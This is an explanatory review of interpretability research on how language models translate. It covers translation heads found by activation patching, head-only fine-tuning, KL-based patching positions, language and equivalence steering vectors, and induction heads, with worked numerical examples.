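Zhang and colleagues also studied translation between non-English languages. When the model translated the word for "book" from German or Russian into Chinese, the MLP contributions in layers 16 to 26 were closer to the English word than to its equivalents in the other languages, and the similarity to English then fell. Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B showed a similar pattern when translating from French and Japanese. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models convert the source word to an English-like representation and then produce the target word from it.

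PaperNotes says that this confirms that English plays a causal role, but the analysis it describes only measures similarity. The researchers didn't change the English-like part of the vector to see whether the translation changed. A vector can be close to an English word without the model using that word. Suppose the model represents the concept of a book as (1, 0), the English word as (0.96, 0.28) and the Chinese word as (0.6, 0.8). The concept's similarity is 0.96 to the English word and 0.6 to the Chinese one, so a model that goes straight from the concept to the Chinese word would still appear to pass through English. This could easily happen in a model trained mostly on English, whose concepts may lie closest to English words.

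Interventions can test this more directly. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024) used activation patching to change the concept and the language of a translation independently, which suggests that the languages share representations of meaning.

### Training only the important heads

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the same heads stayed important as a model received more training. The set of important heads changed after continued pre-training on large amounts of text, but hardly changed after fine-tuning, the shorter stage that trains a model for particular tasks. Fine-tuning may therefore work more by improving heads that the model already uses for translation than by adding new ones.

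If so, it might be enough to fine-tune those heads and leave the rest of the model alone. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B on human translations from FLORES-200 and from the 2017 to 2022 editions of WMT, an annual translation competition, then tested it on the 2023 and 2024 editions. They compared training the selected heads with training the whole model and with training randomly chosen parts that had the same number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The first version of the paper gives these BLEU scores:

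| | Before training | Whole model | Selected heads | Random parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters trained | none | 6.7 billion | 0.27 billion | 0.27 billion |
| Chinese to English | 15.6 | 20.4 | 21.3 | 16.9 |
| German to English | 24.8 | 35.4 | 37.1 | 32.5 |
| Russian to English | 20.2 | 25.8 | 27.8 | 23.7 |
| English to Chinese | 17.0 | 30.3 | 30.7 | 26.4 |
| English to German | 13.0 | 27.9 | 27.6 | 22.7 |
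| English to Russian | 12.8 | 19.5 | 20.1 | 15.8 |

Training only the selected heads was about twice as fast as training the whole model and did slightly better in five of the six directions. One of those five, English to Chinese, is uncertain because another table in the same version of the paper gives the selected heads a score of 27.6 instead of 30.7, which would put them 2.7 points behind the whole model.

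Training an equal number of randomly chosen parameters produced 23 to 69 percent of the gain from training the selected heads, depending on the translation direction. Much of the improvement therefore comes from training on translations, regardless of which parameters are trained. The rest could come from choosing the right heads or from choosing the right layers, since the random parameters were not necessarily in the same layers as the selected heads.

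Training the whole model also made it worse at other things. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, fell from 45.9 to 42.6 after training on translation into English, and to 40.2 after training in the other direction. Training only the selected heads kept the score at about 46, but so did training only the randomly chosen parts. Training few parameters protected the model's other abilities, regardless of which parameters were chosen.

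The whole-model baseline may also have been weak. Training 64 selected heads and all the MLPs gave 22.5 BLEU from Chinese to English, 2.1 points more than training the whole model. In Mistral-7B, whole-model training for translation out of English cut the MMLU score from 62.7 to 43.0. Such a large drop suggests that gentler training might have produced a better result.

Zhang and colleagues say that 64 heads are enough to match whole-model training. One head in Llama-2-7B has about 2.1 million parameters, so 64 heads have 0.134 billion. The 0.27 billion in the table corresponds to 128 heads. But a separate test from Chinese to English, in which they varied the number of heads, does support the claim:

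| Heads trained | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 96 | 128 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 18.7 | 20.0 | 20.4 | 21.3 | 21.0 | 21.1 | 21.3 |

Tuning 32 heads matches the score of 20.4 from tuning the whole model, and the score stops improving at 64 heads. Tuning only the eight highest-ranked heads reached 18.7, against 16.9 for random parts with 16 times as many parameters. This comparison is probably the best evidence in the tuning experiments that the ranking picks out useful heads. However, at most 51 heads could have passed the 1 percent threshold for crucial heads, so if the threshold applied to the same ranking, the group of 64 included some that hadn't passed.

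Zhang and colleagues chose the heads using single words but trained and tested the model on whole sentences. They take the improvement as evidence that the crucial heads also matter for sentences. It does show that training these heads is a good way to improve sentence translation. But training changes what a head does, so a head could become useful for translating sentences even if it played little part in that before.

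## How are heads found for whole sentences?

A translated sentence usually has many tokens, so experimenters testing a head must decide where in the translation to measure its effect. Lasnier and colleagues developed a rule for this and used it to look for language heads, which convey which language to write in, and equivalence heads, which convey that the translation should mean the same as the source.

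### Three versions of a prompt

Their prompts contain no instruction. A clean prompt has five source sentences with their translations, followed by a sixth sentence for the model to translate. The model has to infer from the examples that it should translate, and into which language.

The researchers made two corrupted prompts from each clean one by changing only the example translations. Here is an invented English-to-French case, shortened to three examples:

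| Source sentence | Clean prompt | Mixed languages | Random French sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop is closed. | Le magasin est fermé. | La tienda está cerrada. | Le train part à midi. |
| My brother lives in Rome. | Mon frère habite à Rome. | Мой брат живёт в Риме. | Il pleut depuis hier. |
| The soup is hot. | La soupe est chaude. | A sopa está quente. | Elle a perdu ses clés. |
| The dog is sleeping. | ? | ? | ? |

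In the mixed-language prompt, every example is still a correct translation, but none is in French. The translations use languages from a list of eight (French, Spanish, Portuguese, Japanese, Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Russian), excluding the source and target languages. The examples indicate that "The dog is sleeping" should be translated, but not that the translation should be in French.

In the prompt with random sentences, every answer is in French, but none means the same as its source sentence. The examples therefore show that the output should be in French, but not that it should keep the meaning of the source.

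A head is a language head if its clean output helps undo the effect of the mixed languages, and an equivalence head if its clean output helps undo the effect of the random sentences.

Lasnier and colleagues shuffled the 997 development sentences of FLORES and divided them into groups of six. Each group has five examples and one sentence to translate, which gives 166 sets of prompts for each translation direction.

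### Choosing where to patch

The correct answer in the example is the whole sentence "Le chien dort." Averaging a head's effect over all the tokens in a sentence can hide a large effect on one of them, because many tokens in a long sentence are easy to predict from the ones before them. If a head changes the log-probability of one token by 2 and has no effect on the other 29, the average change is only 0.07.

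Lasnier and colleagues instead look for the token where the corruption makes the most difference. They give the model the correct translation one token at a time, once after the clean prompt and once after the corrupted one, and compare the probabilities it assigns to the next token at each step. The two runs differ only in the examples, because the model is always given the correct previous tokens rather than its own guesses (teacher forcing).

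They measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(w) × ln[P(w) / Q(w)]

P(w) is the probability of token w after the clean prompt, Q(w) is its probability after the corrupted one, and the sum covers every token in the vocabulary. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, "Le" and "El". The clean prompt gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the corrupted prompt gives each 0.5. The divergence is:

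0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 ≈ 0.37

The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. It depends on which set comes first, so swapping P and Q here would give 0.51. Lasnier and colleagues always put the clean prompt's probabilities first.

The next table applies the rule to the whole answer. Its probabilities are invented, and it treats all the incorrect tokens as one to keep the calculation to two terms.

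| Answer so far | Correct next token | Probability, clean | Probability, mixed languages | KL | Probability, random French | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | Le | 0.90 | 0.50 | **0.37** | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| Le | chien | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.20 | **1.15** |
| Le chien | dort | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.23 |

For the mixed languages, the rule picks the first token, because once "Le" is in place, the answer itself suggests French and the examples matter less. For the random sentences, it picks the second token, because many French sentences begin with "Le" whatever they are about, but "chien" is likely only if the model is translating. The researchers then add the correct translation up to the chosen point to both prompts and test each head on the next token.

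The rule has a weakness because KL divergence compares the probabilities of all the tokens, while the patching score depends only on the correct token. If the reference translation uses a rare word that is unlikely after either prompt, the divergence could still be large because the prompts favor different common words. Patching at that point would reveal little about which heads help produce the correct word.

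### Patching in an average

The researchers score each head with ordinary activation patching, except that they patch in an average:

Δ = ln p(correct token | corrupted prompt, head's output replaced by its clean average) − ln p(correct token | corrupted prompt)

The replacement is the head's average output over many clean prompts, not its output on the matching clean prompt, and this greatly affects what the method can find. Suppose a head outputs two numbers, the first signalling French and the second helping to produce a particular word. On three clean prompts with different sentences, it outputs (4, 5), (4, −3) and (4, −2). The average is (4, 0), which keeps the signal for French but loses the information about which word to produce.

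Suppose the head outputs (0, 5) on the corrupted prompt about the dog. Patching changes this to (4, 0), which restores the signal for French but removes the head's information about the dog. If the model needed that information, Δ will understate how much the head helps with the language, and could even be negative. A head that carried only information about the dog would go from (0, 5) to (0, 0), so patching it couldn't help. The method therefore favors heads whose output is similar for every sentence. This is suitable for finding signals about the task, but it will miss heads that carry the content of the sentence.

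Later heads can respond to the change, so the scores are less biased toward the last layers than those from path patching. But the researchers patch one head at a time, so they could miss heads that work only in combination.

Δ also has an upper limit, because no probability can exceed 1. If the correct token already has a probability of 0.80 in the corrupted run, Δ can be at most ln(1/0.80), or 0.22. If that probability is 0.05, Δ can be as high as 3.0. This limit may help explain why language heads scored lower for translation into English. Lasnier and colleagues attribute the difference to Gemma's mostly English training data. A model that tends to write English anyway will often start with the right word even when the examples are in other languages, which leaves less probability for any head to restore.

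### How few heads stand out

Lasnier and colleagues studied 11 models: five sizes of Gemma 3, three of Qwen3, two of Llama 3.2, and Llama-2-7B. They tested translation in 20 directions, to and from English for each of ten languages: Arabic, Chinese, French, Hindi, Japanese, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish, Swahili and Wolof.

The evidence is most detailed for Gemma-3-12B, the only model with separate results for every translation direction. For most other models, the paper shows individual results for a few directions out of English.

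Only 5 to 10 heads scored much higher than the rest, and they were largely the same in every translation direction. The researchers describe this as fewer than 1 percent of all heads and note that it fits the finding by Zhang and colleagues that fewer than 5 percent matter for single words. The two figures aren't directly comparable, though, because Zhang and colleagues counted every head that passed a fixed threshold, while the 5 to 10 heads are those whose scores stand out.

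The paper gives Gemma-3-12B a total of 1,024 heads, which appears to be a mistake. A configuration file on Hugging Face, apparently for a model of this size, lists 48 layers with 16 heads each, or 768 heads. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) also gives 16 heads for Gemma-3-12B. The attention viewer on Neuronpedia's *Gemma-3-12B* page includes a layer 47, which would be the last of 48 if the count starts from zero. The total doesn't match the larger Gemma-3-27B either, whose configuration on Hugging Face lists 62 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,984 heads. Llama-2-7B does have 1,024 heads, so the number may have come from that model.

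The correction makes little difference to the result. Out of 768 heads, 5 would be 0.7 percent and 10 would be 1.3 percent, so "about 1 percent" is a safer description than "fewer than 1 percent".

### How much the two groups overlap

To compare the language heads with the equivalence heads, the researchers took the top 5 percent of each ranking and calculated the Jaccard index. This is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one of them:

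J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If two lists of four heads share one head, they contain seven different heads altogether, and the index is 1/7, or about 0.14. Identical lists score 1, and lists with nothing in common score 0.

The index was 0.13 for Gemma-3-12B and typically below 0.2 across the models and directions. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the two groups are mostly separate.

The index makes the overlap look smaller than it is. The top 5 percent of 768 heads is about 38 heads. Two lists of 38 with an index of 0.13 share about nine heads, nearly a quarter of each list. Two random lists would share about two heads on average, for an index of roughly 0.03. So most of the heads on each list are missing from the other, but a head that ranks high for one function is more likely than an average head to rank high for the other.

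Some of the shared heads might help the model use examples of any kind, and others might carry both signals. The index can't distinguish these possibilities, and it weights all the heads on a list equally. Each list is also several times longer than the group of 5 to 10 heads that stand out. If the lower-ranked heads have similar scores, small random differences could decide which of them are included. That would tend to reduce the overlap even if the two functions used many of the same heads.

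It would be useful to compare the overlap of 0.13 with the overlap between two lists made with the same corruption but different sentences. If those two lists were nearly identical, 0.13 would be strong evidence of separate groups, but it would be weaker evidence if they also differed a lot.

### Does the choice of token or examples matter?

The KL rule matters little for finding the top heads. Lasnier and colleagues repeated the search with Gemma-3-4B, translating from English into French, but tested the heads on the first token of the answer, the third, or one chosen at random. The top heads were similar each time. Testing on the first token gave the same two top language heads as the KL rule, (24, 0) and (17, 7).

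This makes sense for language heads, because the first word usually shows which language the answer is in, unless it is something like a name. It is more surprising for equivalence heads, because many French sentences start with the same few words, but even the first token can depend on the meaning. "Le" is a plausible start for a translation of "The dog is sleeping", but not of "She often reads novels", so identifying the task as translation can help the model predict the first token.

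The researchers used each set of heads to steer four Gemma 3 models and compared the BLEU scores of the resulting translations. The choice of token made little difference for Gemma-3-12B but mattered more for the smaller models. The first token tended to work well for mid-sized models, and later or random tokens worked better for smaller ones. The KL rule was competitive at every size, so its main advantage is that experimenters don't have to find the best position for each model by trial and error.

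The number of examples in the prompt also made little difference, as long as there was at least one. In Gemma-3-12B, again translating from English into French, the researchers found much the same heads with 1 example as with 20. With no examples, all the scores were low. This is expected because the clean and corrupted prompts differ only in their examples, so without examples they are identical and a patch has nothing to restore.

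The result with one example also helps rule out another explanation for the language heads. When the corrupted prompt has five examples in mixed languages, a head might score high because it signals that the clean prompt's answers are all in the same language, regardless of which one. A single example can't mix languages, so if it is in Spanish, the corrupted prompt points to Spanish instead of French. Finding the same heads in this case suggests that they help specify the language itself, although the researchers checked this in only one direction.

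The results are less clear for very small models. In Gemma-3-270M, more heads had large effects, and several had negative scores, especially with the random sentences. Qwen3-0.6B also had negative scores, and in both families these largely disappeared as the models got bigger. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that small models have trouble distinguishing the clean prompts from the corrupted ones, particularly when both are in the same language. Replacing a head's output with an average could also contribute, since it removes information about the sentence that a small model may have no other way to get.

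A similar problem arises when a model has learned little of the target language. Qwen models write Swahili poorly, and almost no head stood out when they translated into it. A clean prompt can't make the right Swahili word much more likely if the model hasn't learned that word. The method can therefore find the heads for a task only if the model can do the task reasonably well.

### Does translation have exactly two parts?

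Lasnier and colleagues divided translation into two parts before they ran the experiment. They reasoned that a translation has to be in the right language and mean the same as the source, and they designed one corruption for each requirement. Two corruptions will produce two rankings of heads however many parts translation has, so getting two rankings is not evidence that translation has two parts.

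A third corruption could yield another group of heads. For example, the examples in the clean prompt could always translate "you" as the formal "vous", while those in the corrupted prompt could switch between "vous" and the informal "tu". Every example would still be a correct French translation, but the corrupted prompt would no longer indicate how formal the output should be. Any heads that restored "vous" could be called formality heads, and they might overlap very little with the other two groups.

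The two corruptions also can't reveal which heads carry the content of the source sentence, because the sentence about the dog is the same in all three prompts and averaging removes most of the information about it from a head's output. The token alignment heads that Liu and colleagues found could carry that content and still get low scores here. Zhang and colleagues divided their heads into three groups instead of two, and their source and positional heads don't correspond neatly to either language or equivalence heads.

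*Separating Tongue from Thought* tested whether a model represents a word's meaning separately from its language, or whether the two are tied together so that each pair of languages needs its own way of translating. The researchers averaged the model's internal representations of the same concept from prompts in several input languages and patched in the result. This raised the probability of the right Chinese word. If meaning and language were tied together, the different languages should have interfered with one another and lowered that probability. The paper compares the averaging to a majority vote, which cancels out the noise and keeps the shared concept.

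This supports the idea that meaning and output language are separable, but "meaning" here is the concept behind a particular word, such as "dog". The equivalence heads signal that the answer should match the source, whatever the source is about. A model could have that signal without the concept, just as a person can know that they should translate a sentence without understanding it. On this evidence, translation involves at least the content, the instruction to preserve it and the choice of language.

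Each corruption may also change more than one thing. Sentences in FLORES often contain names and numbers, which tend to look the same in translation. In the example above, "Rome" appears in both "My brother lives in Rome" and "Mon frère habite à Rome", but not in "Il pleut depuis hier". A head that responded to repeated names could therefore look like an equivalence head without responding to the sentence's meaning.

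An experimenter could test for this by choosing wrong answers that contain the right names, such as "Le pape a quitté Rome hier" ("The pope left Rome yesterday"). Heads that still scored high would be responding to more than the repeated name.

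## What happens when these heads are removed or their outputs are added?

A patching score measures a head's effect on one token. To test whether the heads matter for whole translations, Lasnier and colleagues removed the heads when the prompt asked for a translation, and added the heads' average outputs when it didn't. They scored the results on the FLORES test sentences with BLEU and with MetricX, an automatic measure that runs from 0 to 25, where higher scores mean more errors. They also used a language-identification program to check whether the output was in the target language.

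### Removing the heads

In the removal tests, the prompt named the source and target languages but contained no examples. The researchers set the outputs of the top-ranked language heads and equivalence heads to zero, varying the share of each kind separately. In Gemma-3-12B, 1 percent of the heads is about eight. As a control, they removed an equal number of randomly chosen heads, choosing a new set for each generation.

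Removing 1 percent was enough to make the translations much worse, while removing random heads did less damage. The kind of damage depended on the direction:

| Heads removed | Translating out of English | Translating into English |
|---|---|---|
| Language heads | quality collapses, and the output mixes languages | quality declines gradually, and the output stays in English |
| Equivalence heads | quality declines gradually, with copied source text and poor translations | quality drops sharply, but the output stays in English |

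In one English-to-French example, the model without its language heads began a sentence in French, continued with "dióxido de carbono" (Spanish or Portuguese) and finished in English. In another, it switched from French to English at "un homme appelé Aristarchus said that the Solar System". Without the equivalence heads, it reduced two sentences about the goal of science and the scientific method to one French sentence saying only that science aims to understand the world around us.

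The examples are less clear-cut than the table. Of the four sentences shown, one still came out entirely in French without the language heads, and two were still good translations without the equivalence heads. For the passage about science, the model without the language heads wrote a general description of the scientific method in English, losing the content of the source as well as the target language. Some language heads may help with both, which would fit the partial overlap between the two groups. Or, because the source was already in English, the model may have had nothing left to translate once it was writing in English. Lasnier and colleagues chose these sentences to illustrate failures, so the examples don't show how often each kind of failure occurs.

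The researchers found the heads using prompts that contained examples but no instruction. Removing these heads damaged translation when the prompt had only an instruction, which suggests that the model uses many of the same heads whether the user asks with examples or an instruction.

Zeroing the heads could cause general disruption that accounts for part of a gradual decline. Such disruption is less likely to explain the language switching, because a disrupted model could just as easily have written bad French.

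### Is English the default?

Lasnier and colleagues suggest that the two directions differ because the model learned mostly from English text. If it writes English by default, it needs the language heads to write French but not English.

An earlier experiment on Llama-2-7B supports this, because the model was biased toward English even with all its heads intact. *Mitigating the Language Mismatch and Repetition Issues in LLM-based Machine Translation* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) counted how often the model answered in the wrong language when the prompt named the target language but contained no examples. It did so in 45 percent of translations from English to German and 33 percent from English to Chinese, but only 5 percent from Chinese to English and 2 percent from German to English.

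However, both experiments used only language pairs that include English, and both wrote the instruction or the language labels in English. The model could be defaulting to the language of the prompt instead of the main language of its training data. It is less likely to be defaulting to the language of the source sentence, because a model translating from French into English without its language heads still writes English.

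Translating from French into Portuguese would be a better test because neither language is English. If English is the default, removing the language heads should still push the output toward English. If this also happened when the instruction was written in French, the prompt's language would not be the cause. Repeating the test on a model trained mainly on Chinese would show whether the default depends on the training data.

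The default to English explains why language heads have a small effect on translation into English, but not why equivalence heads have a large one. One possible reason is that a request to write French after an English sentence already suggests translation, while a request to write English does not if the model would have written English anyway. The model may therefore depend more on the equivalence heads when translating into English.

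### Function vectors

The idea of adding head outputs to a model comes from Todd, Li and colleagues' *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023). They studied simple tasks such as giving the opposite of a word, the capital of a country or the French translation of an English word. Each clean prompt contained several examples of one task, and each corrupted prompt paired the same inputs with the wrong outputs. They patched each head's average clean output into the corrupted run and measured the change in the correct answer's probability. Lasnier and colleagues later patched heads in the same way but measured the change in log-probability.

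They averaged this change over many tasks and kept the heads with the highest scores, which in GPT-J meant 10 of its 448 heads. The function vector for a task is the sum of these heads' average outputs on that task:

function vector = average output of head 1 + … + average output of head 10

The researchers added this vector to the residual stream at a single layer, about a third of the way through the model, at the last token of a prompt that contained only a new input. Across six tasks, accuracy rose from 5.5 to 57.5 percent in GPT-J and from 8.2 to 83.8 percent in the much larger Llama 2 70B. These results cover only inputs that the model could answer correctly when given ten examples, so they measure how well the vector triggers an ability the model already has.

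The choice of heads mattered, since GPT-J reached only 9.5 percent when the researchers added the average of the whole residual stream at the same layer instead of the selected heads' outputs.

The English–French vector worked 44.7 percent of the time in GPT-J. Although it came from single words, it sometimes led the model to translate more than one word. After "The word 'daily' means", GPT-J normally continued with "every day", but with the vector it wrote "tous les jours".

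Todd and colleagues describe a function vector as triggering a task without carrying it out. Their evidence is that the vectors worked well in the early and middle layers but had much less effect in late ones. A vector that contained the finished answer should still work near the end of the model, but one that only triggers the task needs enough later layers to carry it out.

### From single words to sentences

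Wang and colleagues tried to fix wrong-language output in Llama-2-7B with function vectors. Their clean prompts had ten sentences with translations, and the corrupted prompts paired the sentences with the wrong translations. They scored each head by its effect on the probability of the whole target sentence, kept the top 32 of 1,024 heads, and added the sum of those heads' average outputs at layer 11.

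The vector reduced wrong-language output in Chinese-to-English translation by 73 percent, from 4.9 percent of translations to about 1.3 percent, but BLEU fell from 17.1 to about 10.7. When the prompt contained one example, the vector also made the model repeat itself almost six times as often, though the rate was still only about 2 percent. In English-to-German translation, the vector cut wrong-language output by 92 percent but did not improve BLEU.

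The researchers then kept only the heads that ranked highly in all four of their translation directions. They also stopped adding the whole vector at one point, and instead divided it evenly among the heads. The table converts their percentage changes back into scores:

| Direction | Wrong language, before | Wrong language, after | BLEU before | BLEU after | BLEU with five examples instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
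| English to German | 45.2% | 6.3% | 12.6 | 22.3 | 25.4 |
| English to Chinese | 32.7% | 9.8% | 16.3 | 20.4 | 28.9 |
| German to English | 2.2% | 1.5% | 35.3 | 35.2 | 37.1 |
| Chinese to English | 4.9% | 2.2% | 17.1 | 14.7 | 19.3 |

The first version of these vectors didn't improve translation quality. The refined version raised BLEU considerably for translation out of English, although Lasnier and colleagues say that the vectors don't improve quality. It didn't help with translation into English, where the model rarely used the wrong language even without the vectors.

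The gain for German seems to come almost entirely from the model answering in German more often. Without the vector, the outputs that were in German and free of repetition already scored 21.9 BLEU, close to the model's overall score of 22.3 with the vector. For Chinese, the corresponding outputs scored 25.3 without the vector, which is higher than the model's overall score with it.

These heads also reduced wrong-language output, which is unexpected given how they were selected. The wrong translations in the corrupted prompts were still in the target language, as in the random-sentence prompts that Lasnier and colleagues used to find equivalence heads. The comparison therefore selected for heads that signal a match with the source, not for heads that signal German. One possible explanation is that a head's average output includes everything it normally writes, which could include the language.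 Alternatively, a stronger signal to translate may have been enough, because the prompt already named German.

### Adding language and equivalence vectors

Lasnier and colleagues kept the two signals apart by building a separate steering vector from the average output of each language head and equivalence head. In each layer that contained a chosen head, they changed the residual stream as follows:

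new stream = old stream + α × (sum of the vectors for the chosen heads in that layer)

The amplification factor α was usually 1. In the toy head from the first section, the output matrix turned (a, b) into (a, b, b − a), so if the head's average output is (4, 0), its steering vector is (4, 0, −4). Adding α times this vector to a stream of (1, 2, 0) gives (5, 2, −4) when α = 1 and (3, 2, −2) when α = 0.5.

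The researchers made this change for every token that the model generated, using a prompt that contained only "Q:", the source sentence and "A:".

In Gemma-3-12B, adding vectors for 1 percent of each kind of head gave translations at least as good as those from an explicit instruction. The average scores for translation out of English were 34.9 BLEU and 4.7 MetricX. Lasnier and colleagues compare these with 37.51 BLEU and 4.06 MetricX for ordinary prompts with five examples, a gap of 2.6 BLEU points. But in their table, they label the five-example scores as averages over all 20 directions, including the ten into English. Translation into English is usually easier, so the gap could be smaller if both averages covered only the ten directions out of English.

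Steering also worked nearly as well as the instruction in the 1B and 4B versions of Gemma 3, particularly for translation into English. In the 270M version it worked much better than the instruction, because such a small model often fails to follow instructions. That model evidently had some ability to translate that the instruction didn't bring out.

*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports less success with the same family of models. In that study, function vectors had not yet made Gemma 3 models perform tasks without examples, even with 48 heads in the 12B version. The study followed Todd and colleagues in adding the heads' outputs as one sum at the last token of the prompt, whereas Lasnier and colleagues added each head's vector in its own layer and kept adding it as the model wrote. Either difference could have affected the results, as could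 the choice of tasks.

Lasnier and colleagues describe a comparison with random heads for removal but not for addition. This is a gap because every average comes from prompts full of translations, so averages from other heads might also contain some of the signal. Wang and colleagues made the comparison for addition in Llama-2-7B. They chose 12 heads using English-to-German prompts and added those heads' outputs in the other three directions. This reduced wrong-language output and improved quality far more than adding the outputs of 12 random heads did.

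### One kind of vector at a time

Lasnier and colleagues found that translation out of English got worse when they added only one kind of vector. They give five English-to-French examples:

| Subject of the sentence | Equivalence vectors only | Language vectors only |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's blockade of Germany | French translation | "Vrai" |
| Hu on cutting carbon emissions | Chinese translation | French translation |
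| The size of those cuts | Chinese translation | French translation |
| An outbreak in India | Spanish translation | French translation |
| Simon's work before The Simpsons | French translation | "Vrai" |

"Vrai" means "true", which is a sensible French reply if the model takes the sentence after "Q:" as a claim to judge, but it isn't a translation. In the other three cases, adding the language vectors alone produced a full translation. This supports the idea that a signal to write French after an English sentence can itself lead the model to translate. Adding only one kind of vector is therefore unreliable, though it sometimes works.

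The model switched from English to another language in all five cases, even though repeating the English sentence would have preserved its meaning. The equivalence vectors therefore did more than signal sameness of meaning. They seem to prompt translation without specifying the language. The sentence's content may influence which language the model uses, since both Chinese outputs came from sentences about China. With only five selected examples, this is a guess.

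The vectors could include more than their name suggests, partly because the researchers used the corrupted prompts only to choose the heads. The vectors contain the heads' whole average output on clean prompts, including anything the heads would also have written on the corrupted ones. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) builds function vectors from deviations instead of raw averages. A similar approach here would subtract a head's average output on the random-sentence prompts from its average on the clean ones. If the head writes "use French" equally strongly in both cases, the subtraction removes it and leaves only the signal that the sentences should match.

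### How strong should the signal be?

The researchers varied α in three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. The best values were between 0.5 and 3. Negative values, which push the stream in the opposite direction, were extremely disruptive, and very large positive values could also stop the model from working properly.

Using fewer heads required a higher α. That makes sense if several heads write similar signals that add up. If four heads each contribute 1 unit and the model needs 4, using only two of them would require an α of 2. But a larger α also multiplies everything else in those two heads' vectors, which may be why raising α can make up for missing heads only up to a point.

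The number of examples in the clean prompts also affected the vectors. In Gemma-3-12B, the quality of steered translations rose and fell much as it did when the model saw the examples directly. It dropped a little when the researchers averaged over prompts with many examples, up to 50. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that a fixed number of vectors can hold only a limited amount of information from the examples.

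### Moving vectors between language pairs

If equivalence vectors encode only the instruction to translate, they should work for any pair of languages. Lasnier and colleagues tested this in Gemma-3-12B by combining language vectors from one translation direction with equivalence vectors from another. For example, they could use language vectors from English–French and equivalence vectors from Japanese–English, then check whether the model still translated into French.

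Translation quality stayed about the same for most combinations. The exception was Wolof, a West African language that the model writes poorly. The researchers suggest that the vectors are worse for Wolof because the model has learned too little of the language to represent the task well.

They also compared the average output vectors of the top head of each kind across translation directions. For the equivalence head, the cosine similarity between directions was generally between 0.7 and 0.9, and about 0.9 for directions with the same source or the same target. For the language head, it was high only when the target languages were the same, related or similarly written, as with Spanish and Portuguese or Japanese and Chinese. Directions involving Wolof scored about 0.3 lower than the rest.

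The researchers checked whether the similarity was high only because each head's output is much the same on any text. They averaged the same heads' outputs over 1,000 passages of ordinary web text, and the equivalence vectors had almost no similarity to that average. The vectors therefore reflect something about the translation prompts, but those prompts all share a format of five questions and answers followed by a sixth question. The random-sentence prompts would be a stricter baseline because they have the same format without the matching meanings.

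The steering results are better evidence that the equivalence signal itself transfers, since vectors taken from one language pair produced translations in another. However, every translation direction in the experiment included English, so it is still unknown whether a vector transfers between pairs with no language in common, such as from French–Japanese to Russian–Arabic.

### Turning the vectors into words

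Researchers can also decode a vector by calculating which tokens would score highest if it were the model's final residual stream. Lasnier and colleagues did this for the top head of each kind and listed the first 20 tokens.

In Gemma-3-4B, the language vector for French gave "French", "Quebec" and "France", along with French words such as "pour". The Swahili vector gave "Tanzania" and "Kenya", and the Portuguese vector gave "Brazilian" and "Portugal". The equivalence vectors gave a mixture of languages and scripts with no obvious meaning. In Gemma-3-12B, "Vegetation", "Planting" and a Greek word appeared for all five target languages tested, which is further evidence that the vectors are similar across directions.

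The pattern has exceptions. In Gemma-3-12B, the language vector for Swahili produced mostly Malay or Indonesian, Japanese, and Polish words, and hardly any Swahili. In Gemma-3-1B, most of the top tokens from the equivalence vector for Chinese were Chinese. The smallest model's vectors decoded mostly to noise.

A list of top tokens is also a poor guide to what a vector does. Todd and colleagues found that their English–French function vector decoded to nonsense, although it made GPT-J translate. A new vector built to match the original's 100 highest-ranked tokens worked only 4.8 percent of the time, compared with 44.7 percent for the original. A vector built to match the scores of all 50,000 or so tokens reached 42.0 percent, so most of the useful information lay outside the top 100. Decoding also skips the later layers, which transform a vector before the model uses it to predict a token.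 The odd words from the equivalence vectors therefore don't rule out a language signal, and "France" among a French vector's top tokens doesn't prove that the vector works by making that word more likely.

### What steering can prove

Lasnier and colleagues say the steering results show that the heads are sufficient to induce translation. That is a reasonable claim about starting a translation, but readers could mistake it for a claim that these heads do the translating.

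The steering vectors alone can't supply the content of a translation, because the researchers compute each vector from one set of sentences and then add the same vector while the model translates a thousand different ones. The vector is the same for "The dog is sleeping" and "The shop is closed", so the model must get the content from the prompt, through parts that the researchers left in place. The token alignment heads that Liu and colleagues found could supply the source words, and Zhang and colleagues found that MLPs process what the heads extract. The vectors are sufficient for translation in the same sense as an instruction such as "Translate into French", which starts a translation but doesn't contain the translated text.

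The chosen heads might still carry some content. Steering adds the average to a head's own output instead of replacing it, so the head can still pass on information about the current sentence. Removing a head by zeroing its output doesn't rule this out either, because it removes the signal and any content together.

Replacing each head's output with its clean average would test whether the heads carry part of the sentence as well as a general signal for French. The head in the previous section wrote (4, 5) on one sentence and (4, 0) on average. Zeroing its output removes both the signal for French and the help with a particular word, while using the average removes only the help with the word. If the model translated normally with the averages in place, the heads would be supplying only the general signal. If the translations were in French but had the wrong content, the heads would also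 be carrying part of the sentence.

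## Are translation heads a kind of copying head?

Translation repeats the content of its source in different words, so it could be a loose form of copying. Researchers worked out how attention heads copy text exactly before they studied translation closely. That copying mechanism is a useful starting point because some heads seem to both copy and translate.

### Induction heads

An induction head continues a pattern from earlier in the text. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it makes "sat" more likely, because "sat" followed "cat" the first time. In general, if B followed A earlier and the text has just reached A again, the head promotes B. Olsson and colleagues describe two heads in different layers that do this together:

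1. At every position, a head in an earlier layer adds information about the previous token. The vector at "sat" now records that "cat" came just before it.
2. At the second "cat", the induction head's query matches that record. The head attends to "sat" and raises its logit.

The second head needs the first one's output, so a model with only one layer can't form induction heads.

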